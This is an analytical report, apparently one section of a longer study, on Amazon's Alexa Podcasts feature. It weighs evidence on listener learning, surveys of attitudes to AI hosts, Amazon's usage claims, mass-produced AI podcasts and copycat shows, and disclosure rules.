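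Knowing that a voice is synthetic can make people more forgiving of it. In *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (2024), synthetic voices told real people's stories to protect their identities. One listener who didn't know this took the lack of emotion as a sign of "a mostly made up story". Some informed listeners praised the emotion in the voice, which uninformed listeners rarely did. The researchers suggest that informed listeners may have lowered their standards for expressiveness. Those listeners also knew that the voice spoke for a real person, which an Alexa host does not.

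### Whether listeners notice errors

No experiment described here planted false statements in an AI podcast to test whether listeners would notice them. The closest is *Human detection of political deepfakes across transcripts audio and video*, in which 2,215 people tried to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. They relied more on how something was said than on what was said. That would be a poor strategy with Alexa, because the same synthetic voice reads true and false sentences in the same confident tone. Some of the experiments also warned participants about fakes, whereas someone listening while they cook is paying attention to the cooking.

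Suspicion can also distract listeners from learning. One of the economics students told researchers that she had been "half-listening, waiting for a mistake" until she learned that a tutor had checked the podcast. She said she then relaxed and learned. Another student said the label made him more critical. Dang and Nguyen point out that nobody has compared checked and unchecked versions of the same AI materials, so it is unknown whether the checking, the label or just the extra material helped. The tutor spent about half an hour a week producing and checking the materials, and found the first drafts usable but not fit for release. Alexa+ makes each episode for one person, so no tutor could check every listener's episodes.

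Researchers could test listeners by planting an error in an episode, such as the claim that Vespasian opened the Colosseum. They would ask listeners afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, and a week later who opened the Colosseum. Both questions are necessary because a listener who missed the error may also have forgotten the claim.

### Months of listening

PAIGE's students had to hear the whole podcast and knew that a quiz would follow. People listen less when they aren't required to. *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts* cites a study in which only 60% of pharmacy students finished an AI podcast. Twenty-six of the 221 Indian students who answered a survey after the two-week listening period had heard none of the six episodes, even though the subject was on their syllabus.

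Alexa users choose their own topics, which could help them learn. Someone who asks about sourdough because a loaf has just failed has a better reason to remember the answer than a student paid $7 to study philosophy. But Alexa users may also be driving or washing up while they listen. About a third of the Indian students listened mainly while travelling or doing chores. Those who listened on a commute gained 1.3 points less than those who studied at home, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true gap could be almost five points, or the commuters could have gained more.

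A single session can't show whether the novelty of the hosts wears off over months, or whether listeners grow used to them and stop questioning what they hear. These quizzes also don't show what happens when the material is wrong, because they test recall of facts that the researchers believed to be true. Listeners who remembered more of an inaccurate episode would also remember more of its mistakes.

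## What surveys and usage figures show about demand

Audience surveys and usage figures are better evidence of whether people would choose an AI-made episode for themselves than experiments in which students listen because a researcher asks them to. The surveys are the more direct evidence, because some include questions about AI hosts, whereas Amazon's figures cover Alexa+ as a whole.

### What people say about AI hosts

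*Is AI the Newest Talent in Podcast Narration?* (2025), by the audience research company Edison Research, reports that 22% of Americans aged 13 and over who consume podcasts every week said they had ever listened to one "narrated by an artificially generated (AI) voice". The survey was conducted in the second quarter of 2025. The figure includes anyone who switched off after a minute. It leaves out people who mistook a synthetic voice for a human one, so the true share may well be higher. Edison thought the figure had probably "grown dramatically" over the previous year or so, which is plausible, but it had no earlier figure for comparison.

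Radio Ink's *Edison’s Evolving Ear Finds Limits to AI Acceptance in Audio* reports that about a quarter of people in their first year of listening had tried an AI-narrated podcast, only slightly more than the fifth of long-term listeners who had. In their comments, listeners accepted AI for jobs such as transcription and editing but objected to it for hosting and banter. These comments are better evidence of why listeners object than of how many do.

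Edison Research surveyed American weekly podcast consumers aged 13 and over in the first quarter of 2026 for *The Podcast Consumer 2026* (2026). It asked whether they "approve or disapprove of podcasts using generative AI" for each of twelve steps in making a show. These are seven of the results.

| Use of generative AI | Approve |
| --- | --- |
| Conducting research | 69% |
| Brainstorming ideas | 69% |
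| Generating a transcript | 60% |
| Generating a script | 48% |
| Editing audio from a human host | 43% |
| Writing social media posts | 38% |
| Hosting the podcast with an AI-generated voice | 25% |

Alexa+ does the research, writes the script and supplies the hosts, so it combines one of the most widely accepted uses of AI with the least accepted one. The 75% who did not say they approved of AI hosts may include people with no opinion, because the published chart shows only approvals. Edison's slides also omit the sample size. More people accept AI for a show's script than for its social media posts, which is a little odd, and perhaps many of them had not thought much about either.

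The wording is a bigger problem when applying the results to Alexa Podcasts, because most people would take "podcasts" to mean published shows. A listener could hate the idea of a synthetic voice replacing a favourite presenter and still be happy for Alexa to explain pickleball strategy.

In the same survey, 62% considered AI a threat to the credibility of podcasts, 59% to their creativity and 57% to their quality. Edison Research (2026) called listeners' views on AI "nuanced" when it released the study in June. Some listeners are attached enough to human-made shows to help fund them, with 21% saying they had given money to a podcast in the previous year.

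Audiobook listeners appear much more receptive to AI. In June 2025, 70% of American audiobook listeners aged 18 and over told the Audio Publishers Association that they were "willing to try" an AI-narrated book, down from 77% in 2023. Sounds Profitable's *How Do Humans Feel About AI Voices In Podcasting?* (2025) notes that 70% is still a large majority, but that the respondents don't necessarily listen to podcasts. The question also sets a lower bar than Edison's, because people can be willing to try something they don't approve of. The gap between 70% and 25% therefore need not reflect any difference between books and podcasts.

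### What people say about AI and news

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, runs a much larger survey, but its questions on AI use are about chatbots. For *Digital News Report 2026* (Egan, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), the polling company YouGov questioned 97,520 people online in 48 markets between mid-January and the end of February 2026. The American sample was 2,058 people. YouGov asked which of a list of sources people had "used in the last week as a source of news". Ten per cent chose AI chatbots, up from 7% a year earlier, while news podcasts stayed at 11%.

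The global rise may not apply to Amazon's customers, because the United States was among the countries with no increase. The survey also counted only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the 10% may leave out people who asked a smart speaker for the news. YouGov finished its main interviews more than two months before Alexa Podcasts launched.

Only 20% of people worldwide said they trusted chatbots' answers about news, compared with 37% who trusted news overall. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts trust at 44% among people who use chatbots for news. Using chatbots may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to start using them.

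The feature these users liked most was the ability to ask follow-up questions, which 42% chose. An Alexa episode is a finished recording. A listener can presumably stop it to ask the assistant a question, but that is less convenient than typing one to a chatbot. The popularity of chatbots for news is therefore only a rough guide to demand for Alexa episodes.

### Amazon's figures

In March 2026, about a month after Alexa+ became available to everyone in the United States, Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) published an interview with Moz Thomas, who directs Prime benefits at Amazon. He said that "tens of millions of members" were using the assistant and that customers were talking to Alexa twice as much as before. He added that use of new technology usually plateaus once the novelty wears off, but that use of Alexa+ was still growing.

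These are Amazon's claims about its own product, and Thomas did not define a user or an interaction. Setting a timer takes one sentence, while working out what to cook may take ten, so if each sentence counts as an interaction, the total could double without anyone using Alexa more often.

Average use per customer can also rise because light users leave. Suppose 80 customers speak to Alexa five times a week and 20 speak to it 30 times. The average is ten. If all 80 light users stopped, it would rise to 30. Thomas said the number of users was growing every week, which makes this less likely to be the main explanation, but the total can still grow while light users leave if more new customers join.

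Later reports point the same way. Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, wrote in August that conversation volume on Amazon's television devices had nearly doubled. By then every Fire TV device in the United States had Alexa+ for free, even in homes without Prime. But choosing something to watch is a short task with an immediate reward, so the result is weak evidence that people want a ten-minute lesson.

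According to Thomas, most customers had long conversations on the Alexa website, while Echo devices also got more quick requests for things like music and household essentials. Someone used to giving an Echo short commands may never think of ordering an episode from it. However, 66% of weekly podcast consumers told Edison in early 2026 that they listened most often at home, where people keep their Echo devices.

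The figure of tens of millions is believable. EMARKETER forecast in *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* that 22.7% of the US population, or about 79 million people, would use Alexa in the year of the upgrade, and that the new version would reach most of them. But not all of them chose it. Ticong explained in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* that the assistant was already live on some members' devices, so they had to decide whether to keep it or try to turn it off. By October, Prime members could also use it on tablets, in the app and on the web, according to Hively (2026) in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*.

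Amazon reported a much larger number for a different product, Alexa for Shopping, which replaced the shopping assistant Rufus in May. It had more than 350 million users over twelve months, according to Retail Dive's (2026) report on Amazon's second-quarter results. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the count had passed 400 million by the end of October. That is more than the population of the United States, where Alexa Podcasts launched.

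None of these figures counts podcast episodes. Thomas gave his two months before the feature existed.

### From access to habit

A company can choose to announce how many people have access, have activated the service, have played a first episode or listen regularly. Prime gives people access, and the automatic upgrade activated Alexa+ for many of them. Playing a first episode shows curiosity, possibly just about how the hosts sound. Only repeated listening shows that people have made the feature part of their routine.

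Many more people can try a feature than keep using it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40 million people use Alexa+ and 5% of them make an episode. That is two million people, a number large enough to publicize. If one in ten is still making episodes three months later, the feature has 200,000 regular users, or 0.5% of everyone on Alexa+.

Now suppose only 1% try it but half of them keep using it. The feature again has 200,000 regular users, although only 400,000 people have ever made an episode. The feature clearly satisfies its users better in this second case, but the first would look five times as popular if Amazon announced only how many people had tried it. That total also never falls when people lose interest.

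Even the number of episodes Alexa makes would overstate listening. Asking for an episode takes little effort, and someone who wants to listen while cooking may finish before it is ready. Students did not always listen to the AI podcasts that researchers gave them. To measure listening, Amazon would need to report how many episodes people play and how much of each one they hear.

Listening figures for Google's Audio Overview would be only a partial guide to demand for Alexa Podcasts. Audio Overview's users often have a reason to study the documents they supply, such as an upcoming exam, so they might finish those episodes but abandon one about a topic of casual interest, such as shooting stars.

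### Do people use what they say they reject?

In podcast surveys from 2025, 22% had tried an AI-narrated podcast, and in 2026, 25% approved of AI hosts, but the published totals don't show how much these groups overlap. They could be largely the same people, in which case most listeners are doing what their opinions would predict, or mostly different people, which would mean that many who tried an AI voice disliked it. Even alongside Amazon's growth figures, the surveys therefore don't establish that people reject AI audio in principle but use it when a company offers it.

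Egan and colleagues found that people increasingly get news from social media, video and AI, while worries about trust and misinformation are rising. They call this an "apparent paradox", but the people adopting the technology may not be the same people who worry about it.

The trust figure for chatbot users is better evidence because it covers the people who use the product. If 44% of them trust the answers, the other 56% do not say they do. Weekly users make up 10% of the sample, so between 5% and 6% of all respondents get news from chatbots without expressing trust in them. This suggests at least a mild gap between opinion and use.

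People who distrust chatbots may still find them useful for translating a foreign article or finding one to read. Of those who use chatbots for news, 42% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the original sources, though the institute warns that people's actual behaviour may differ from what they report. Sceptical podcast listeners may not have a link they can use to check what they hear.

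Proper evidence would compare what people say about AI hosts with what the same people choose to hear. Researchers could ask a few thousand Alexa+ users for their opinion of AI hosts, then wait a month or two so the survey is no longer on their minds. Whenever one of those users asked for an episode on a topic, such as Rome, the app would offer an AI-made episode and a human-hosted one of similar length, clearly labelled and in random order. The researchers would record which one the user chose, how much of it they heard and what they chose three months later.

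The claim would hold if people who had said they disapproved picked the AI episode about as often as everyone else. It would be more interesting if they picked the human host whenever there was one and accepted the AI otherwise, because their survey answers would then have been accurate and Amazon could still have a popular product. None of the surveys or company figures described here connects a person's opinions with what that person listens to. Amazon is in the best position to run such a test, since it controls the app and could log what people play.

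### Who might benefit most

People who cannot easily read a screen are an obvious audience. They can ask for an episode and change its plan by voice, without opening a web page. But screen readers already speak articles aloud in the journalist's own words. Alexa+ adds the ability to find several sources and condense them, though this makes them harder to check. Blind users might also find the notification that an episode is ready awkward if they have to tap the screen to play it.

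Edison's published results on AI hosts treat weekly podcast consumers as one group, so they can't show whether blind listeners are keener on AI hosts than others. They also leave out the 55% of Americans aged 12 and over who don't consume podcasts weekly. Some of those people may avoid podcasts because of the chat and the hour-long episodes, and might like a five-minute summary. Others don't enjoy learning by ear, whether the host is human or synthetic.

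The other promising group is people whose subject no show covers. Comedy and true crime top Edison's list of podcast topics, with news sixth and history eighth, so the popularity of podcasts is weak evidence of demand for "audio lessons". Amazon's own suggestions are not especially neglected subjects either, and podcasts about ancient Rome, for example, are easy to find. Alexa would be more useful to someone restoring a particular model of 1970s motorcycle, or moving to a small town and wondering how its school board works. Such subjects may also have few good sources for Alexa+ to retrieve, so the episodes that people most need could be among the least reliable. Amazon could estimate the size of this group by comparing users' requests with the shows already on Amazon Music, then check whether users whose requests had no match came back for a second episode.

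## AI-made shows and the work of podcasters

Alexa+ makes each episode for the person who asked, and Amazon does not describe a way to publish it. Other companies use similar technology to make shows for public directories such as Apple Podcasts and Spotify, where they appear in search results alongside shows with human hosts. A private episode takes a listener away from a podcaster only if the user would otherwise have played that podcast. A public AI show can also draw people who were searching for the podcast by name, and it competes for the same advertising. Most of the evidence about podcasters' work concerns public shows, so little of it applies directly to Alexa Podcasts.

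### The Podcast Index count

Some coverage of Amazon's launch mentioned that 39% of new podcasts were probably AI-made. The figure comes from the Podcast Index, an open directory of about 4.7 million podcasts that app makers can use. Shortly before the launch, Bloomberg reported that 4,243 of the 10,871 feeds created in nine days showed signs of being AI-generated, as cited in Landymore's *Approaching Half of New Podcasts Appear to Be AI Slop*. TechRadar's *Alexa+ can now create AI podcasts about the news* calls this a survey, but it is an automated count in which the Podcast Index uses AI to identify the AI shows, according to Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones*.

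The index also publishes a report on the previous 24 hours, and the share in it varies widely. Daily figures for April appear in the Podnews article, in Podnews Weekly Review's *New podcasts from AI now outnumber new podcasts from humans* (2026), in PodcastVideos' *Podcast Index 2026 Data Analysis* (2026) and on the trade site radioinfo (2026).

| Period in 2026 | New feeds | Possibly AI-made | Probably legitimate | Reported by |
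| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day in mid-April | Not given | 45.7% | 44.6% | Podnews |
| One day later that week | Not given | 30% | 54% | Podnews Weekly Review |
| 29–30 April | 1,387 | 16.7% | 65% | PodcastVideos |
| 24 hours, as of 30 April | 2,159 | 24.4% | 60.2% | radioinfo |
| Nine days in spring | 10,871 | 39% | Not given | Landymore |

Most of the remaining feeds are suspected spam or gambling promotions. The two counts from the end of April cover nearly the same period, but one implies 232 AI shows and the other more than 500, which may be because a large batch arrived between them. One company, Inception Point AI, added 325 shows on one Tuesday in April, almost a fifth of that day's total. The nine-day figure is better evidence than any one day's count because it averages out such batches, though nine days is still a short period.

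The count of AI-made shows may be too high or too low. It may include shows made by people who used an LLM only to write the description, and miss carefully produced shows that use a good synthetic voice. PodcastVideos advises podcasters to write accurate, distinctive titles and full descriptions so that filters don't flag them by mistake. It also reports that the index had flagged nearly 14% of new feeds "authoritatively", compared with 16.7% as possibly AI-made, so some labels rest on weaker evidence than others. None of these reports gives an error rate.

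AI's share also rises if fewer people start podcasts, even if the number of new AI shows stays the same. RAIN News' *October podcast production drops 36% to 12-month low (Listen Notes)* reports that new shows fell between November 2024 and October 2025 in a different directory, which removes AI fakes.

In early May, *More Than a Third of All New Podcasts Are AI-Generated* reported another daily count, close to the nine-day figure. The index still updates its report, but the press doesn't seem to have covered any later share.

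These percentages don't measure listening. The 4,243 feeds are less than 0.1% of the shows in the index, and a year at that pace would add less than 4%. Many would also be hard to find, since only a third of the new feeds in the PodcastVideos count were already in Apple Podcasts.

### How mass production pays

Inception Point AI is the best-known mass producer of AI-made podcasts. Its chief executive is Jeanine Wright, a former chief operating officer of the podcast company Wondery. TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* describes how the company's eight employees worked in late 2025. AI models scanned the internet for topics, an employee chose one and paired it with one of more than 120 synthetic hosts, and the software generated the episode in about an hour. Each episode cost about $1. By spring 2026, Wright claimed the company had more than 10,000 active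 shows, over 2,500 of them made in the previous three weeks.

According to TheWrap, an episode needs only 20 listeners to turn a profit. Bloomberg's *Startup CEO Vows to Keep Mass Publishing AI Podcasts* (2025) gives the threshold as 20 impressions, meaning 20 plays of an advertisement. These thresholds differ because a listener who hears two advertisements counts as two impressions. Either way, the company would have to earn five cents per listener or impression, or $50 per thousand, to recover the dollar it spends on an episode.

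That looks optimistic. James Cridland, the editor of Podnews, estimated on Podnews Weekly Review that 2,000 listeners might bring in $5. At that rate an episode would need 400 listeners to cover its cost. He was improvising, so his number may be well off, but the company's own totals allow a rough check. TheWrap reported 12 million downloads across about 175,000 episodes, an average of 69. If every episode cost $1, the company had to earn about 1.5 cents per download to break even:

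$175,000 ÷ 12,000,000 ≈ $0.015

The company would have taken in $600,000 at five cents and $30,000 at Cridland's rate, and $30,000 wouldn't cover the cost of making the episodes, even before wages. The business could therefore be quite profitable or lose money, depending on advertising rates that the company has not published.

Downloads also overstate interest. Cridland pointed out that Apple Podcasts downloads several episodes automatically and that these shows often open with two advertisements. The company earns money even if a listener was looking for another podcast and leaves after hearing both ads. Wright can correctly say that people are listening even if few of them come back.

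The company told Podnews in 2025 that a person reviews its health and wellness episodes, and it told TheWrap that it uses several LLMs to catch invented facts. It still released a Spanish biography of the Argentine writer Julio Cortázar that included, in English, the AI's question about which Cortázar to discuss. But Cridland checked every claim in one of the company's episodes about vaccination and found them all correct. One episode can't establish much, but it is a reason not to assume that cheap shows are always inaccurate.

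### Copies and Meta's Muse

The clearest harm to podcasters comes from imitation. In April 2026 a new studio copied the names and cover designs of 75 successful history podcasts, with small changes. The presenter of *History of the Germans* was investigating a fall in his show's numbers when he found an AI-made daily show called *History of the Germans Podcast*. He feared that people would try the copy, think it was his and never return. The copy was plainly meant to be mistaken for the original, though the fall in his numbers may have had other causes.

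The man behind the studio, Ibnul Jaif Farabi, now makes sports podcasts. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) reported on 19 November that his Beatline network makes over 2,000 podcasts a day, none of which discloses its use of AI. By his own figures, the network had 158,208 downloads in 30 days. At that pace, he would have made about 60,000 episodes in that time, averaging fewer than three downloads each. The network may still take downloads from better sports shows.

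Other networks draw on news reports. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that The Daily News Now! was releasing about 11,000 episodes a day across at least 433 shows in early 2026. One episode about a pole vaulter at Duke University appeared 17 minutes after the student newspaper's article and repeated almost all of its facts. The network's creator, Corey Cambridge, said such cases were errors and made up a tiny fraction of its output. Amazon, by contrast, has agreements with many of the publishers whose work Alexa+ uses.

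Meta has now made this kind of production available to anyone with its assistant, Muse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse, announced on 8 September, as an agent that works on longer tasks than a typical chatbot and runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026), published on 11 November, reports that Muse can research a podcast, record it with artificial voices and host it on Meta's servers. Podnews had found more than 20 such shows. One came from a man calling himself Charles Mayfield, who claimed to run a podcast network with university internships. Podnews doubted that he was real.

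Twenty shows are few compared with Inception Point's thousands, but Muse is relevant to Alexa because it is also a personal assistant and can publish what it makes. Amazon designed Alexa episodes to be private, but it could presumably add an RSS feed easily, so an update could remove the difference between Alexa Podcasts and the public shows.

### The case against Amazon's launch

The day after Amazon's announcement, Mashable's *Amazon’s AI-generated Alexa+ podcasts are utter podslop* (2026) argued that the feature essentially replaces a whole team of producers and presenters. It also argued that people listen for the hosts and that no Alexa setting can reproduce their personalities. It contrasted carefully researched history shows with two AI voices reciting generic facts about Rome.

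These two objections are in tension, because if people listen mainly for the hosts, as Mashable argues, Alexa will take little of their audience. Both could still be true for different kinds of show. A comedian with devoted fans is unlikely to lose many listeners to Alexa. The presenter of a five-minute news summary or an introduction to sourdough is easier to replace, as are the researchers behind such shows, whose names listeners rarely know.

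Techdirt is more concerned with expertise. It argues that Amazon is repackaging what other people know and selling it back as something new, and it doubts that real experts will be heard amid so much AI-made audio. This is a strong objection to the public networks, which crowd search results, but a weaker one to Alexa. Although Techdirt writes that Amazon has begun "mass producing" podcasts, Alexa+ makes an episode when somebody requests it, and nobody else has to scroll past it. Experts could still lose listeners if people stop searching for shows because asking Alexa is quicker.

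The usual defense of AI-made shows is that they can serve subjects no human show covers, though companies also make them about subjects that get plenty of coverage. Wright told TheWrap that low costs allow shows that were "never commercially viable before", and her company, Inception Point, makes local weather reports and pollen trackers. No studio would hire a presenter to read the pollen count for one small town, so such a show takes nobody's job. The same is true of an Alexa episode about a subject with no podcast of its own. But Inception Point also made a biography series about Anna Wintour and several shows about the killing of Charlie Kirk, which human journalists were covering intensively.

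### Jobs and income

No published figures appear to isolate the effect of AI on podcast jobs, voice work or advertising rates. The few available numbers can be explained in more than one way.

Podcasters earned $629 million in 2025 on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators, according to Podnews Weekly Review. That was 33% more than in 2024, even though Inception Point was already publishing thousands of AI-made episodes a week in 2025. This suggests that AI shows had not discouraged fans from paying podcasters they like. But the money was split among 47,000 podcasters, an average of about $13,400 each, and the median is probably much lower. Podcasters who rely on advertising might have had a much worse year, and the figures predate Amazon's launch.

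Business failures are just as hard to interpret as evidence of AI's effects. The British podcast company Message Heard went into voluntary liquidation in November 2026, making staff redundant and leaving fourteen freelancers unpaid. Podnews does not blame AI, and the company had apparently lost more than $5.3 million over the previous four years.

Public AI shows could hurt podcasters most through advertising. Cridland explained that in automated sales, an advertiser may buy a number of plays to a type of listener, such as women in Virginia, without choosing a show. An AI show can then sell the same thing as a human one, and more supply should push the price down. Del Colliano, in *The Fake AI Podcast Boom*, fears that scale, rather than quality, will set the price of attention. Nobody has yet shown that prices have fallen for this reason. Podcasters too small to attract their own sponsors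 would be the most exposed, because a sponsor who wants a particular presenter to recommend a product can't get that from an AI show. Alexa episodes carried no outside advertising at launch, so they didn't add to the supply of ad space.

*The Thieves Guild*, a fantasy drama with AI voices, has reached a million downloads, and Podnews praises it as an example of AI used with human oversight. The drama needs a whole cast, so using AI may have taken work from several voice actors, or the show might never have been made with a paid cast. Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* mentions a less worrying case, in which the Paris company Worldcrunch used AI, with human curation, to translate an Italian journalist's series for a wider audience.

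The most useful evidence about Alexa Podcasts would be how much time people spend listening to human-hosted shows before and after they start making episodes with it. Amazon may already have this data because it also runs Amazon Music.

### Labels and disclosure

Spotify began putting "Verified by Spotify" badges on podcasts in the same week as Amazon's launch. The badge means that Spotify has confirmed who the hosts and publishers are and reviewed the show against its standards for authenticity and trust. TechRadar overstated this in its headline, which presents the badge as proof that a show is "definitely from humans". Spotify also considers listener activity, so a new human podcast with a tiny audience might lack a badge, and a missing badge is not evidence of AI. It is unclear whether an established publisher could get a badge for a show that openly uses synthetic hosts.

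Reports disagree on whether Apple requires podcasters to disclose their use of AI. TheWrap wrote in late 2025 that none of Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube required this, while Cridland said in April 2026 that Apple does. Apple may have changed its rules in between. TheWrap also wrote that all Inception Point hosts identify themselves as AI, but Podnews found no disclosure in the company's knitting show in September 2025 or in its Cortázar biography in April 2026. Disclosure rules that rely on producers to label their own shows work badly when producers don't want to do so.

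Cutting off the money may work better. According to Sounds Profitable's *Industry on Generative AI Podcast Content*, the hosting company RSS.com allows automated advertising only on shows with a paid subscription and at least ten listeners in the past 30 days. It also withdraws advertising from shows it judges to be slop, and may remove them. Farabi has not found a host that will pay him since Podnews exposed his copies in April, and now asks for donations, but he still makes 2,000 podcasts a day. Hosts have a reason to be lenient, because they keep part of the advertising revenue. Spreaker, which hosts Inception Point's shows, keeps 41%, according to Podnews' *Podcast Index*.

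The Podcast Index hides shows it has marked as spam or AI-made from the apps that use its data, but keeps them on file for researchers. In Podnews Weekly Review's *Fixing podcasting's AI slop and spam problem*, RSS.com co-founder Alberto Betella discussed another option, putting the AI disclosure in the RSS feed. None of these measures affects private Alexa episodes.

Some disclosure laws could apply to Alexa Podcasts. California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect in August 2026, requires large providers of generative AI to embed information about origin in the audio their systems create. The requirement applies whether or not anyone publishes the audio, so it appears to cover private episodes. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, but Amazon has confirmed Alexa Podcasts only in the United States. These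 marks could help platforms identify Alexa episodes uploaded as public shows. They are inaudible, however, so someone who overhears an episode would not learn from them that it is AI-made, and Amazon has not said whether the hosts introduce themselves as synthetic.
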